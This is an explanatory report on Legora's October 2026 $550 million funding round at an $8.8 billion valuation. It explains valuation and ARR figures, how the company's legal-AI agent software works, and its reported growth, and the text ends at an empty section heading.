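# Legora's $550 million funding round at an $8.8 billion valuation (October 2026)

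## The October 2026 deal and the terms needed to read it

Legora is a Swedish company that sells legal AI, which is software for legal work such as research, contract review and drafting. The software uses language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Legora's customers are law firms and companies' own (in-house) legal departments. On 21 October 2026, Legora announced that investors had put in $550 million at a price that values the whole company at $8.8 billion. That is about 44 times its yearly subscription income, so the price makes sense only if that income keeps growing for a long time.

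Max Junestrand, now the chief executive, and his co-founders started Legora in Stockholm in 2023 under the name Leya. In September of that year the law firm Mannheimer Swartling took the start-up into its innovation lab, according to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026). In *We just raised another $550 million to bring AI to the legal*, a letter that Fortune published the day after the deal, Junestrand (2026) calls the firm one of the largest in the Nordics and Legora's first big customer. The start-up's first office was a conference room at the firm, and its developers built the product alongside the firm's lawyers. The product went on general sale in October 2024, and the company took its present name in February 2025. By the time of the deal it had more than 1,000 employees in 18 offices, and the United States had become its largest market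 by revenue.

### The round and the people who bought

The deal is a Series E, the fifth lettered round in which the company has sold new shares to investors. Atreides Management, a US investment firm, led it. *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides at $8.8B* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five other new investors: J.P. Morgan, Fidelity, Capital Group, Baron Capital and Glade Brook.

Most of these buyers are not venture capital firms. Fidelity, Capital Group and Baron run mutual funds, which pool ordinary investors' savings and hold mainly publicly traded shares. When such firms also buy into private companies, investors call them "crossover" holders. Atreides is similar but more like a hedge fund. Glade Brook specialises in growing technology companies, most of them private. J.P. Morgan is a bank, and may be the kind of buyer Legora had in mind when it spoke of bringing in institutions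 that already work with law firms and legal departments. *Legora Raised a $550 Million Series E at an $8.8 Billion Valuation* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reports that remark but does not name the institutions.

The returning investors are mostly venture capital firms, which buy into young companies and expect many of them to fail. These include Accel, Benchmark, Bessemer Venture Partners, General Catalyst, Menlo Ventures, Redpoint Ventures and Airtree, an Australian firm that first invested in Legora in March 2026 (Bacudo, 2026, *Legora raises USD $550 million at USD $8.8 billion*). ICONIQ and Insight put much of their money into somewhat older companies. Salesforce Ventures is the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, and Sands Capital is an asset manager that holds both listed and private shares.

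Legora stresses that every major existing investor took part. This is mildly good news about the company, since these investors have seen its accounts for longer than any other outsiders. It is weaker evidence about the price, because existing investors gain on paper from a high valuation and may buy a small amount just to keep their percentage from shrinking. The price a newcomer accepts is better evidence. Atreides may be a newcomer, since it is not among the investors named in The Next Web's *Legal AI platform Legora raises $550m at a $5.55bn valuation*, which covers the previous round. How much each investor put in is not public.

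Legora raised $550 million twice in 2026, first in a Series D in March and again in October, so the headlines are easy to confuse. *Legal AI startup Legora raises $550M at $8.8B to change the face* (Dotson, 2026) gives the company's total funding as $866 million, including the October round. This cannot be right, because the two 2026 rounds alone come to $1.1 billion. The figure fits the total from before October, which would put the new total at about $1.4 billion.

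### What "$8.8 billion" measures

Nobody paid $8.8 billion for anything. Investors paid $550 million for a small part of the company, and the larger figure comes from applying the price of those shares to all the others. There are two ways to quote the result:

- The **post-money valuation** is the price per new share times all shares, counted after the new money has come in. For Legora it is $8.8 billion.
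- The **pre-money valuation** is the post-money valuation minus the new money: $8.8 billion − $0.55 billion = $8.25 billion.

Suppose, using invented share numbers, that Legora had 825 million shares before the deal and raised $550 million by selling 55 million new ones at $10 each. At that price, the old shares are worth $8.25 billion and all 880 million shares are worth $8.8 billion. The buyers of the new shares hold 55/880 of the company, or 6.25%. Everyone else's percentage shrinks, so a founder with 10% before the sale has 9.375% after it. The real share count would give the same percentages, because the buyers' stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation.

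Many headlines give the $8.8 billion without a label, but both Dotson and Bar & Bench's *Legora raises US$550 million from Series E fundraise* specify that it is post-money, meaning that it includes the new investment. *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered talk in August of a valuation above $10 billion. On 22 September Bloomberg reported talks to raise at least $300 million at a pre-money valuation of about $8.5 billion, according to *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking* (Stanciuc, 2026). The final pre-money valuation was slightly lower, at $8.25 billion. The post-money valuation still matched the roughly $8.8 billion implied by the September figures because Legora raised more than the reported minimum. The pre-money gap is only about 3% and Bloomberg's figure was approximate, so the difference is too small to read much into.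 The drop from $10 billion is larger, but figures that leak during talks are often one side's opening bid.

The 6.25% is correct only if every share sold was new. In large late rounds, founders, employees and early investors often sell some of their own shares to the incoming investors, and that money goes to the sellers instead of the company. Neither Bar & Bench, whose text closely follows the company's announcement, nor Stanciuc reports such a sale in Legora's case or rules one out. If $100 million of the $550 million had gone to existing holders, Legora would have received $450 million, the new shares would make up 5.1% of the company, and the pre-money valuation would be $8.35 billion.

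The post-money figure can also overstate a company's value, because it is calculated as though every share carried the same rights as the newest ones. Late investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company cheaply. Where the newest shares have better terms, the ordinary ones are worth less than the figure implies.

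### Annual recurring revenue and the revenue multiple

Legora reports its valuation alongside its **annual recurring revenue** (ARR), which is subscription income at a given moment, scaled to a year. If 100 law firms each pay $10,000 a month today, ARR is $12 million, even if half of them signed up last week.

ARR therefore differs from the revenue a company booked in any year, and the difference is large for a fast-growing company. Legora puts its ARR at more than $200 million and says the second $100 million took less than six months to add. If ARR had risen in a straight line from $100 million to $200 million over exactly six months, it would have averaged $150 million, and the company would have taken in $75 million over that period and less in the six months before.

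Legora's pricing makes its ARR a slightly less reliable measure. Junestrand writes that the company was among the first in legal AI to offer consumption-based pricing, which charges for the amount of work the software does instead of the number of users. Multiplying the current month's bill by twelve fairly describes what a fixed subscription promises, but when the bill varies with use, the same calculation is a forecast that the customer will stay as busy as it is now. Companies decide for themselves how to make that forecast. How much of Legora's ARR comes from consumption-based contracts is unknown.

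A **revenue multiple** is the valuation divided by annual revenue or, for start-ups, usually by ARR. At a valuation of $8.8 billion and ARR of $200 million, Legora's multiple is 44, though the true figure is somewhat lower because its ARR is "more than" $200 million. Investors paid about $44 for each dollar of yearly subscription income, before the company's costs. Investors who pay such prices usually justify them by expecting revenue to grow. If ARR doubled and the valuation stayed the same, the multiple would fall to 22. The $8.8 billion also includes the cash investors had just put in. Without that cash, the pre-money valuation of $8.25 billion is about 41 times ARR.

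Multiples from different sources often differ because the valuation and the revenue come from different dates. In *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*, Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives Clio, which sells software for running a law practice, a multiple of 12.5 on its $5 billion valuation of November 2025. That implies ARR of $400 million. But Sacra also puts Clio's ARR at $500 million by April 2026, which makes the same valuation ten times ARR. Both multiples are correct, but the choice of dates matters more for a company like Legora, whose ARR doubled in half a year. Dividing the same valuation by ARR from the end of that period instead of the start would halve the multiple.

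### What the money is for

Stanciuc reports that Legora plans to expand in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific and to keep developing its platform, the Legora aOS (short for "agentic operating system"). An agent here is a language model that plans and carries out a multi-step task using software tools. Bar & Bench names three products that the money will help bring to customers: agentic intake, in which agents handle requests to a legal team; horizon scanning, which tracks changes in legislation; and legal research. Legora has not said how much it will spend on any of these plans.

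Legora's hiring plans suggest that a good part of the money will go on salaries. In June 2026 Junestrand told the Financial Times that the company meant to grow from about 650 employees to about 1,500 by the end of the year, according to *Legora ska dubbla antalet anställda* (Eriksson, 2026) in the Swedish legal newspaper Dagens Juridik. In October the company said it had more than 1,000, so reaching the target would take several hundred more hires in ten weeks. Some of the new staff will work in Europe, where Legora opened offices in Madrid, Milan and Paris in June, along with an engineering centre in London. *Legora opens Madrid, Milan, Paris offices, London engineering hub* (Dina, 2026) gives a target of 700 employees for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The plans for Asia-Pacific are smaller. Bacudo reports more than 60 people in Sydney, the largest office there, and an expected total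 of over 100 across the region by the end of the year.

Junestrand writes that Legora now has more lawyers than software engineers, and that more than 150 of its staff are "legal engineers", former lawyers who work inside customers' teams. He says that when a large US firm wanted to switch to Legora but needed a task the software could not yet do, one legal engineer left New York for Stockholm that weekend and worked beside the developers for about ten days. The story shows commitment, as Junestrand intends, but it also shows why selling to law firms takes so much capital, since much of what the customer gets is the time of Legora's staff.

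Legora's plans for the money do not include training a general model of its own. It runs on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models, which it buys from firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It does extra training only for narrow jobs where those models fall short. Junestrand puts the cost of training a new generation of model in the billions, more than the entire $550 million round.

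Legora also buys other companies. In July 2026 it acquired Wexler, a London start-up whose software helps litigation lawyers establish the facts of a case from large sets of documents. The new money makes more acquisitions possible, although Bar & Bench does not list them among its uses.

### Plans for a stock market listing

In the same June interview, Junestrand said that Legora had no immediate plans to list its shares. Lewallen (2026) reports in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential listing* that by 6 November the company had been open about wanting to go public when the time is right. Harvey, an American company, is Legora's main rival. It has held preliminary meetings about a possible listing with its law firm, Latham & Watkins, but Lewallen reports that it has no imminent plans to list either.

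HedgeCo.Net takes the list of investors as a sign that Legora is preparing to go public, because mutual fund managers typically invest late in a private company's life. The inference is reasonable, since a fund that already owns shares is a natural buyer of more when a company lists. But the list gives little indication of when Legora might go public, because Fidelity and its peers have held shares in some private technology companies for many years. A listing would require Legora to publish audited accounts showing revenue and losses instead of a rounded ARR figure, which would give outsiders a firmer basis for checking the $8.8 billion valuation than the company's own announcements.

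## How Legora's software does legal work

Legora buys its general-purpose models from other companies, so investors in the October round were paying for the software around those models and for the staff who help customers use it. The current version of the software, Legora aOS, came out in May 2026. Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Launches aOS ‘Agentic Operating System’* (2026) noted that several other companies were also committing fully to agents.

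Most public descriptions of the aOS come from Legora. Its help articles from 2025 describe in detail what a lawyer sees on the screen, which any customer could check. But Legora now keeps most of its Help Center behind a customer login, including the article on how the software reads documents and selects models. *Legora* (Hanson, 2026), a profile for the research publisher Contrary Research, gives an outsider's account but draws heavily on the company's product descriptions. Public accounts of how the software works internally therefore depend largely on Legora's own claims.

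In a hypothetical example, a company wants to buy a software supplier with 500 customer contracts. Some of these may give the customer rights if the supplier's owner changes, such as the right to end the contract. The buyer needs to know this before it signs, because it could be paying for customers who are free to leave. Its lawyers have 20 questions about each contract, so they need 10,000 answers.

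Clause 14 of contract 37 forbids the supplier to "assign" the contract without the customer's consent. Assigning a contract normally means transferring it to another company, which a sale of the supplier's shares does not do, because the supplier remains the party to the contract. But a definition on page 2 extends "assign" to any change in who controls the supplier. The buyer therefore needs this customer's consent, and a lawyer who read only clause 14 would miss that requirement.

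### The seven layers

Hanson counts seven layers in the aOS. The table gives each one a plain name and a job in the example.

| Layer | What it does | In the 500-contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Interpret and write text | Work out what clause 14 means |
| Control software | Chooses a model and tools for each step | Sends each contract and question to a model |
| Data connections | Fetch material from document stores and legal databases | Bring in the 500 contracts |
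| Firm knowledge | Holds playbooks, precedents and standard clauses | Supplies the firm's view of an acceptable clause |
| Legal tools | Review documents in bulk and research the law | Build the grid of 10,000 answers |
| Interfaces | Let lawyers work in a browser, Word or Outlook | Show the answers for checking |
| Security | Limits access and records activity | Keeps the contracts from lawyers on the other side |

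### Models and the software that directs them

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a folder or fill in a spreadsheet by itself. The control software, which Legora calls the "agentic harness", adds that ability. When the model outputs a request to search a folder, the harness runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input.

Legora says the harness also manages memory, chooses models and applies guardrails. It manages memory because a long task can involve more text than a model can take in at once. Guardrails restrict what the agent may do, for example by letting it edit only three named files. The harness can also divide a job among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with narrower instructions. Reviewing the 500 contracts suits this approach because the answers for one contract rarely depend on another.

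Junestrand writes that the software sends each task to the model that does it best, and that Legora runs its own tests on every new model before using it for customer work. In the example, a cheap model might pick out the contract dates while a stronger one interprets clause 14. The company's own account is the only evidence for both the routing and the tests.

When Legora started in 2023, it did not fine-tune a model (train an existing one further on legal material), although many people thought a legal AI company should. Junestrand writes that Legora lacked the money and that fine-tuning did not seem to work at its scale. Most of what lawyers needed was also outside the model: security, privacy, handling large document sets and parsing (turning files into text a model can use). Since then, a better, cheaper model has arrived every few months, and Legora's product has improved with each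 one.

The most convincing of these reasons is that better models keep arriving. A legal model trained in 2023 would be far behind the frontier models of late 2026, and Legora would have had to keep paying for replacements. But Legora's rivals can buy the same models, and Junestrand accepts that "the models stop being the difference" when every serious company builds on them. Buying models also makes Legora dependent on its suppliers. If the company is worth $8.8 billion, most of that value has to come from the other six layers and its staff.

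### Retrieval

The models have never seen the 500 contracts, which are private. At 20 pages each, the contracts would also run to 10,000 pages, usually too much for a model to take in at once. The common solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds the relevant passages and a model then answers from them. Microsoft, whose cloud service supplies models to Legora, confirms that Legora uses this method. Saga's *The road to modern AI systems and how they work*, an explainer from another vendor, outlines the general sequence. A typical system works as follows, though Legora's own design may differ in the details:

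1. The software turns each file into text and cuts the text into passages. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a lawyer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by how close they are to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows *q* and *p*: (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|). It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Many systems also search for keywords.
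3. The software gives the model the question and the highest-ranked passages, each with a label, and an instruction to answer only from those passages.
4. The model writes an answer that includes the labels of the supporting passages. The software turns each label into a link to that place in the document.

Retrieval reduces invented statements because it gives the model the contract's actual wording. Without that text, the model could only produce a clause typical of such contracts. The links also let a lawyer check a quotation in seconds.

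The answer for contract 37 could still be wrong. A search for clauses about a sale of the supplier may find clause 14 but rank the definition on page 2 too low to include. The model would then answer that clause 14 covers only a transfer of the contract, and link to it. The clause seems to support this answer, so a lawyer who follows the link might well agree. The software could avoid this by giving the model the whole contract, which would easily fit in its input. Even then, the model might overlook the definition or misread an exception.

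Foley & Lardner's *Stanford Researchers Analyze Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* summarises an academic study of such errors in other companies' products. In the study, an answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. An answer that links to a real document can still have either fault. The study did not test Legora, but any system that uses retrieval can make both mistakes.

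Links help least when the software reports that a contract does not contain a clause, because there may be no passage to link to. The lawyer could confirm the answer only by searching the whole contract. Move the Needle similarly says that a link cannot establish that the software found every exception. In the 500-contract review, a missed clause is the expensive kind of error because the buyer might learn of the customer's rights only after paying for the company.

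Lawyers can also use retrieval to search statutes and court decisions. For example, if a contract forbids the supplier to "assign" it but does not define the word, the effect of a merger could depend on which country's or state's law applies. Legal research is harder than contract review in one respect, because a decision that a later court has overruled reads just as convincingly as one that still stands. Hanson reports, again from the company's description, that Legora's research tool ranks sources by authority and checks each finding against the statutes and decisions themselves rather than commentary on them.

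Legora bought Qura, a Stockholm company with structured legal databases and search technology, in April 2026 to improve this part of the product. In September it announced work on a citator, a tool that shows how later decisions have treated a case. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that the plan includes hiring a team of attorney-editors to make the software cite cases more accurately. The hiring suggests that Legora does not yet trust software to cite cases accurately on its own.

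### Tabular review

For the 500 contracts, the lawyers would probably use tabular review, a grid in which each row is a document and each column a question. They can import the contracts from the seller's data room, the secure online store that holds documents for a deal, according to Legora's *Tabular Review*. Then they write the questions and choose a format for each answer. Four of the 20 columns might look like this:

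| Question | Format | Correct answer for contract 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a change of ownership give the customer any rights? | Yes/no | Yes |
| Which words create those rights? | Verbatim | Clause 14 and the definition of "assign" |
| What can the customer do? | Tags chosen from a list | Refuse consent |
| When must the supplier ask for consent? | Text | Before the sale |

Legora explains that the software fills in the first ten rows automatically and does the rest when someone clicks a button. Before running the rest, the lawyers can read those ten contracts themselves, compare their answers with the software's and rewrite any question that produced a wrong answer. If contract 37 were among the ten, they could add an instruction to check how each contract defines "assign".

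Each cell opens to show the answer, a short explanation and links to the source. The lawyer can correct the answer, mark it as reviewed or lock it so later runs don't replace it. The explanation can reveal a mistake, for instance if it mentions clause 14 but no definition. But the model writes both the answer and the explanation, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right.

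In 2025, Legora limited each grid to 10,000 cells, the exact size of the example. In practice the job would not quite fit, because Legora counted each attachment as a separate row. A single attached amendment would have forced the lawyers to drop a question or use a second grid. Legora may have raised the limit since then.

Amendments can also cause errors. Suppose a customer agreed in 2024 to delete the change-of-ownership clause from a 2021 contract. If the two documents are in separate rows, the grid will report a clause that no longer applies. According to Legora's *Release Notes* (2026) for April, lawyers can address this by combining related documents into one row, and the software then answers each question again from the whole set. Someone still has to notice that the documents belong together and check that no amendment is missing from the data room.

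The time tabular review saves depends on how much the lawyers check. At 30 seconds a cell, checking all 10,000 would take about 83 hours. A sensible team might read every clause the software found. Among the contracts where it found none, they might search by hand through those of the largest customers and a random sample of the rest. The right sample size depends on the software's error rate.

### Playbooks and other firm knowledge

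The supplier has already signed the 500 contracts, so the buyer's lawyers cannot simply rewrite them. But they can ask for better terms when a contract comes up for renewal, and a playbook can help with that. Bolin, in *Playbooks*, a Legora help article, sets out what a rule contains. A rule on changes of ownership could read:

- **Starting position:** The customer has no rights if the supplier's ownership changes.
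- **Fallback 1:** The same, except that the supplier must tell the customer within 30 days after the change.
- **Fallback 2:** The same as Fallback 1, except that the customer may also end the contract if the new owner is its competitor.
- **Not acceptable:** The contract meets none of the positions above.

The lawyer opens the draft renewal in Microsoft Word and runs the playbook. The software compares the draft with each rule, marks the departures and suggests new wording, which the lawyer can accept or reject. If a clause fits more than one position, the software assigns it to the least favourable one. This is cautious, since a missed problem can harm the client much more than a false alarm, which takes a lawyer a minute to check.

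Bolin warns that words such as "generally" and "reasonable efforts" make the software misclassify clauses. Lawyers use such words all the time, often to leave a decision open. Writing a playbook therefore forces a firm to settle questions that its partners may have answered case by case. The software also evaluates each rule independently. If a lawyer gave the customer a right to leave in return for a higher price, the software would probably still flag that right as a problem, and the lawyer would have to remember the bargain.

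On 5 October 2026 Legora added Skills, reusable instructions for how a team does a particular job. A skill for reviewing contracts could include the warning about definitions of "assign", so the next team would not have to rediscover it. The aOS can also draw on a firm's precedents, standard clauses and previously negotiated positions.

Junestrand argues that a firm's way of working is mostly in people's heads and in disconnected tools, and that the aOS brings it into one system. If so, a firm that has spent years putting its knowledge into Legora may be reluctant to leave, which would support a high valuation. But playbook rules and skills are largely plain-language instructions, much of which a firm could copy into a rival's product. The lawyers' habits and Legora's links to the firm's other systems would probably be harder to transfer.

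### The agent's cycle

With tabular review alone, the lawyer sets up each step. The Legora Agent starts from a goal. Legora's *Release Notes* (2026) for June say that it builds a plan, presents the plan for approval and pauses where a decision needs the lawyer's judgment. Hanson adds that it reviews its own output before delivery. In the example, the cycle would run roughly as follows:

1. **Plan:** A lawyer asks for a report on which customers could leave or withhold consent. The agent proposes to collect the contracts, match the amendments to them, run the 20 questions and draft the report.
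2. **Approval:** The lawyer reads the plan and corrects it, perhaps by adding a question about assignment clauses.
3. **Execution:** The agent sets up the grid, and sub-agents work through the contracts in parallel. The agent flags unclear clauses for the lawyer.
4. **Self-review:** The agent compares the result with the original request and redoes any parts that fall short.
5. **Delivery:** The agent puts a draft report in the team's shared workspace, and the lawyers check it before it goes to the client.

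Jacob Lauritzen, Legora's chief technology officer, described the weak points of such cycles in a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Agents need more than a chat* (2026). One is that a plan can deal only with problems that somebody foresees. The agent finds an odd clause only when it reaches that contract, after the lawyer has approved the plan. Stopping for every question would make the agent slow, so Lauritzen suggests that it should make a provisional decision, log it and carry on. The lawyer can later review the log and reverse the bad decisions. Lauritzen also prefers flagged cells in a grid to a long series of questions in a chat, because the lawyer sees each problem next to the contract it concerns.

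Self-review works well only where the work is easy to check. Lauritzen's example is checking whether a contract defines every special term it uses, which software can do by comparing two lists. It is much harder to check whether a clause will have its intended effect, since the final test comes only if a judge interprets it. In the 500-contract review, software can confirm that every cell has an answer and that every quotation appears in the contract. It has no simple test for the meaning of clause 14, and a model that overlooked the definition once may do so again. "Maybe it works, maybe it doesn't," Lauritzen said of having agents review their own work with no humans involved.

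An early mistake can spread through the later steps. If the grid wrongly has "no" for contract 37, the agent will leave that customer off the list of customers who must consent. The draft report will then understate the income at risk, and the buyer may offer too much. A partner who reads only the report would have no reason to open contract 37.

Legora illustrates the agent's speed with a data room of 100 documents. It describes a deal team of two senior associates and a junior working long nights, with three weeks between receiving the documents and signing the purchase agreement. The agent produces a draft report in 40 minutes. The comparison favors the agent because the three weeks run until signing, while the 40 minutes cover only a draft that lawyers still have to check. Legora names no customer or deal, so the example is weak evidence of how much time a real firm would save.

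### Ethical walls

Ethical walls are barriers inside a law firm that keep one client's material from lawyers acting for an opponent. Suppose the buyer's law firm has another team advising a rival bidder for the same supplier. Some countries allow this if both clients agree, but neither team may see the other's documents. If the rival's team learned how much the buyer was willing to pay, the buyer could lose the deal and the firm could lose a client.

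An ordinary document store can enforce a wall by refusing to open a file. AI software needs more than that:

- Retrieval systems usually keep their own copies of passages, and each copy needs the same restrictions as the original. If the firm puts up a new wall in the middle of a deal, the change has to reach every copy.
- A search for useful precedents may cover the whole firm's documents, so the best match could come from the rival bidder's draft.
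- An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next could carry facts across the wall without opening a forbidden file.

One of Legora's selling points is that the system builds up a firm's knowledge as it works, which can conflict with client confidentiality. The software has to keep the general lesson from a deal, such as a good way to word a clause, and leave out the client's secrets.

Legora says that the aOS enforces ethical walls and limits access according to each person's role. It also connects to the systems that firms already use to do this. In August 2026 Legora extended its link with NetDocuments, a document store for law firms, so that the agent can search for documents within the firm's existing permissions. In the same month Intapp (2026), whose software manages ethical walls for law firms, announced that it would connect its product to Legora in phases. Intapp's *Supercharged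 AI for the practice of law* says the connection checks every document retrieval and agent action before it happens. The check should come first because a lawyer who has read confidential information cannot forget it. It is unclear how much of the connection customers can already use.

Legora says its audit trail records every file the agent opens and every action it takes. Since April, the logs have also covered lawyers' activity across the platform, with the time, user and device. If the buyer suspected a leak, the firm could look up who had opened its documents, but the log would not show whether the software had interpreted them correctly.

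Legora also says it meets security standards such as ISO 27001, for which outside auditors examine how a company protects information. Such an audit is better evidence than the company's own description, but it covers general procedures and does not show that a particular firm's information barriers will work.

Because walls are hard to build, a start-up with a good model and a simple search tool would struggle to win a large firm's trust. This protects Legora somewhat from newcomers, but less from established rivals. Harvey says that most legal AI platforms operate outside the systems that enforce firms' walls, and that its own connection to Intapp is generally available to customers. Harvey has an interest in making its competitors look careless, but its use of the same supplier suggests that Legora's walls give it little advantage over Harvey.

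### Legal engineers

Legora's software depends on good instructions, and many lawyers have never had to write their methods down for a machine, so Legora's legal engineers help them. Junestrand writes that the engineers show customers how the product fits their area of practice and help with their hardest matters. For the 500 contracts, a legal engineer could help write the 20 questions, test them on the first ten rows and save them as a template for the next deal. The engineer might also know to ask about definitions of "assign", which someone without legal training probably wouldn't think to do.

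Junestrand says Legora employs so many legal engineers because changing how a law firm works is harder than building technology. But Legora has more than 2,400 customers, or about 16 for each legal engineer, so most customers cannot have an engineer to themselves all year, and many will have to write and test their own instructions.

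## What Legora reports about its revenue and customers

Most of what outsiders know about Legora's size comes from numbers the company chose to announce. It announced its annual recurring revenue (ARR) twice in 2026. Legora's *Legal teams’ adoption of AI propels Legora past $100 million* (2026), a press release of 2 April, put ARR above $100 million, and the October announcement put it above $200 million. Research firms provide figures for some other dates. Sacra estimates ARR at the ends of 2024 and 2025, and Hanson has figures for March 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which may come from Legora itself.

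| Date | ARR | Source | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Almost $1 million | Hanson | Outside report |
| End of 2024 | About $3 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| End of 2025 | About $50 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| 2 April 2026 | Over $100 million | Legora | Company statement |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $150 million | Hanson | Outside report |
| September 2026 | Over $200 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
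| 21 October 2026 | Over $200 million | Stanciuc | Company statement |

The year-end figures are the weakest. Hanson calls them unverified, but Stanciuc repeated them in August without that warning.

If the estimates are right, ARR grew about 17-fold in 2025, slightly more than doubling every quarter. In the first three quarters of 2026 it rose by about $50 million a quarter, from about $50 million to $200 million, so the quarterly growth rate fell from 100% to 50% and then to 33%. Legora says, accurately, that the first $100 million took almost 18 months and the second less than six, but this comparison makes growth sound as if it were still speeding up.

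These figures are rounded, and "over $200 million" could mean $220 million, but rounding cannot explain the slowdown. If ARR had kept doubling every quarter, it would have reached $400 million by the end of September. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and Legora is ahead of the forecast Junestrand made early in 2026, when he expected at least $200 million by the end of the year. The growth rate from here matters a lot to investors, because adding $50 million a quarter for another year would bring ARR to $400 million, while growing 33% a quarter would bring it to about $630 million.

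### When the 18 months began

Legora says its ARR grew from $1 million to $100 million in "less than 18 months", counting from the product's general launch in October 2024. But Hanson puts ARR at almost $1 million in March 2024, when the founders finished a programme at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. That was about two years before April 2026.

Both accounts can be right. After March 2024 the founders stopped selling for six months to make the product more reliable, so ARR may have stayed just under $1 million until the launch. Legora's count leaves out those months, although the company spent them building the product it later sold. Growing 100-fold requires average growth of about 29% a month over 18 months, or about 21% a month over 24.

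The starting date matters most in comparisons with other companies. Dholakia, Robinson, Yuditski and colleagues (2026), who work for Legora's investor Bessemer, wrote in *Legora: The fastest enterprise business to reach $100M ARR* that the company had outpaced OpenAI and Anthropic. In its own press release, Legora claims only to be one of a small group of companies that grew so quickly. Even counting from its founding in 2023, Legora took only about three years, compared with Bessemer's average of 5.7 years for AI companies. Its growth was exceptional from any starting date, but whether it was the fastest depends on how one counts.

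### Customers, users and staff

Legora usually includes a customer count in its announcements. Its *Legora Attracts $80 Million Series B Funding* (2025) gives the count for May 2025, and PYMNTS's *Legora Raises $150 Million for Collaborative AI Platform for Lawyers* summarises the release from that October. Legora's *$550M Series D* (2026) gives the March 2026 figures. The July figures come from the company description at the end of *Crowell and Moring Marks Six Months of Legora Integration*, a press release from Crowell & Moring, a US law firm that uses the software.

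| Date | Customers | Users | Staff | Offices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 250 | – | – | – | Legora |
| October 2025 | 400 | – | 200 | 5 | PYMNTS |
| 10 March 2026 | 800 | Tens of thousands a day | 400 | – | Legora |
| 2 April 2026 | 1,000+ | – | 400+ | 9 | Legora |
| June 2026 | – | – | 650 | – | Eriksson |
| July 2026 | 1,500+ | 100,000+ | – | – | Crowell & Moring |
| August 2026 | – | – | About 700 | – | Hanson |
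| September 2026 | 2,100 | 130,000 a month | – | – | Sacra |
| 21 October 2026 | 2,400+ | 140,000+ | 1,000+ | 18 | Stanciuc |

Most of the differences between these figures reflect Legora's growth, but some articles used old figures. In August, Stanciuc wrote that Legora had more than 1,000 customers and about 400 staff. Those were the April figures, and by August Legora had reported 1,500 customers and 650 staff. The company's own pages can also be out of date. Legora's *Newsroom* still gave 800 customers even though it listed the April press release, which claimed more than 1,000.

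The staff figures for late summer are also hard to reconcile. Hanson's profile, last updated the day before the October deal, lists 788 employees in one place and about 700 in another. The next day, Legora announced that it had more than 1,000. If headcount rose steadily from 650 in mid-June to 1,000 in late October, it would have passed 800 in August, so Hanson's figures are probably old or based on a different way of counting staff.

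The user counts measure different things. The March figure was for lawyers using Legora daily, and the September figure was for those using it monthly. Stanciuc gives no period for the October figure. Hanson reports a rise from 10,000 lawyers in March to more than 100,000 in July, but Legora already claimed tens of thousands of daily users in March, so the real increase was probably much less than tenfold.

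Customer growth sped up in late summer, with the total rising from 1,500 in July to 2,100 in September. Smaller contracts are a more likely explanation than acquisitions, because they are easier to sell in large numbers. Legora made its first acquisition in March 2026, according to a headline collected by Parsers VC, a database of start-up investments. It then bought Qura in April and Wexler in July. It is unclear how many customers came with these companies, or whether Legora's total includes them. But a start-up as specialised as Wexler is unlikely to have had 600 customers, so acquisitions probably explain little of the rise.

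### Averages per customer, user and employee

The October figures work out at about $83,000 of ARR per customer, $1,400 per user and $200,000 per employee. These are rough, because Legora gives every one of the numbers as "more than" something. Earlier figures allow a comparison over time:

| Date | ARR per customer | ARR per employee |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| June–July 2026 | $100,000 | $231,000 |
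| October 2026 | $83,000 | $200,000 |

An ARR of $240 million would bring the October average back to $100,000 per customer, so rounding may explain part of the fall. But there are also reasons to expect a real fall. In-house legal departments, which tend to be smaller than large law firms, made up more than 40% of new customers in the third quarter. Sacra also reports that Legora and Harvey have been discounting heavily and accepting contracts for as few as five users.

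Sacra estimates the average contract at about $95,000 a year. That equals $200 million divided by September's 2,100 customers, so it is probably the same calculation as the one above and adds little evidence. Sacra says elsewhere that the average fell from about $280,000 to about $100,000, which is hard to believe. Legora had 250 customers in May 2025, and at $280,000 each they would have brought in $70 million a year, but Sacra puts ARR at only $50 million seven months later. The $280,000 figure may describe large law firms instead of all customers.

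Averages also don't show how much of Legora's revenue comes from a few customers. Suppose 50 large firms each paid $2 million a year. They would provide half of Legora's ARR, and the other 2,350 customers would pay about $43,000 each. Losing five of the large firms would reduce ARR as much as losing more than 230 of the others. Such a split is plausible because more than half of the 50 highest-grossing US law firms are customers, but Legora has not published a breakdown.

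The $1,400 per user is less than half the list price of about $3,000 a year that Hanson and Sacra both report, with a minimum of ten users. Hanson traces the price to a competitor's comparison, and Sacra's figure may have the same origin. At $3,000 each, 140,000 users would bring in $420 million a year. Discounts probably account for much of the gap. Some users may also have no paid licence, since Legora lets law firms invite clients into shared workspaces without one and provides its platform to nine US law schools. It is unclear whether the 140,000 includes any of these people.

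ARR per employee has fallen because Legora's staff grew about 2.5-fold between April and October while its ARR doubled. Growing companies often hire ahead of sales, and new salespeople take months to win their first customers. But if Legora reached its target of 1,500 employees by the end of 2026, it would need ARR of $300 million to stay at $200,000 per employee. That would mean adding about $100 million in one quarter, twice its recent pace.

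### How ARR can mislead

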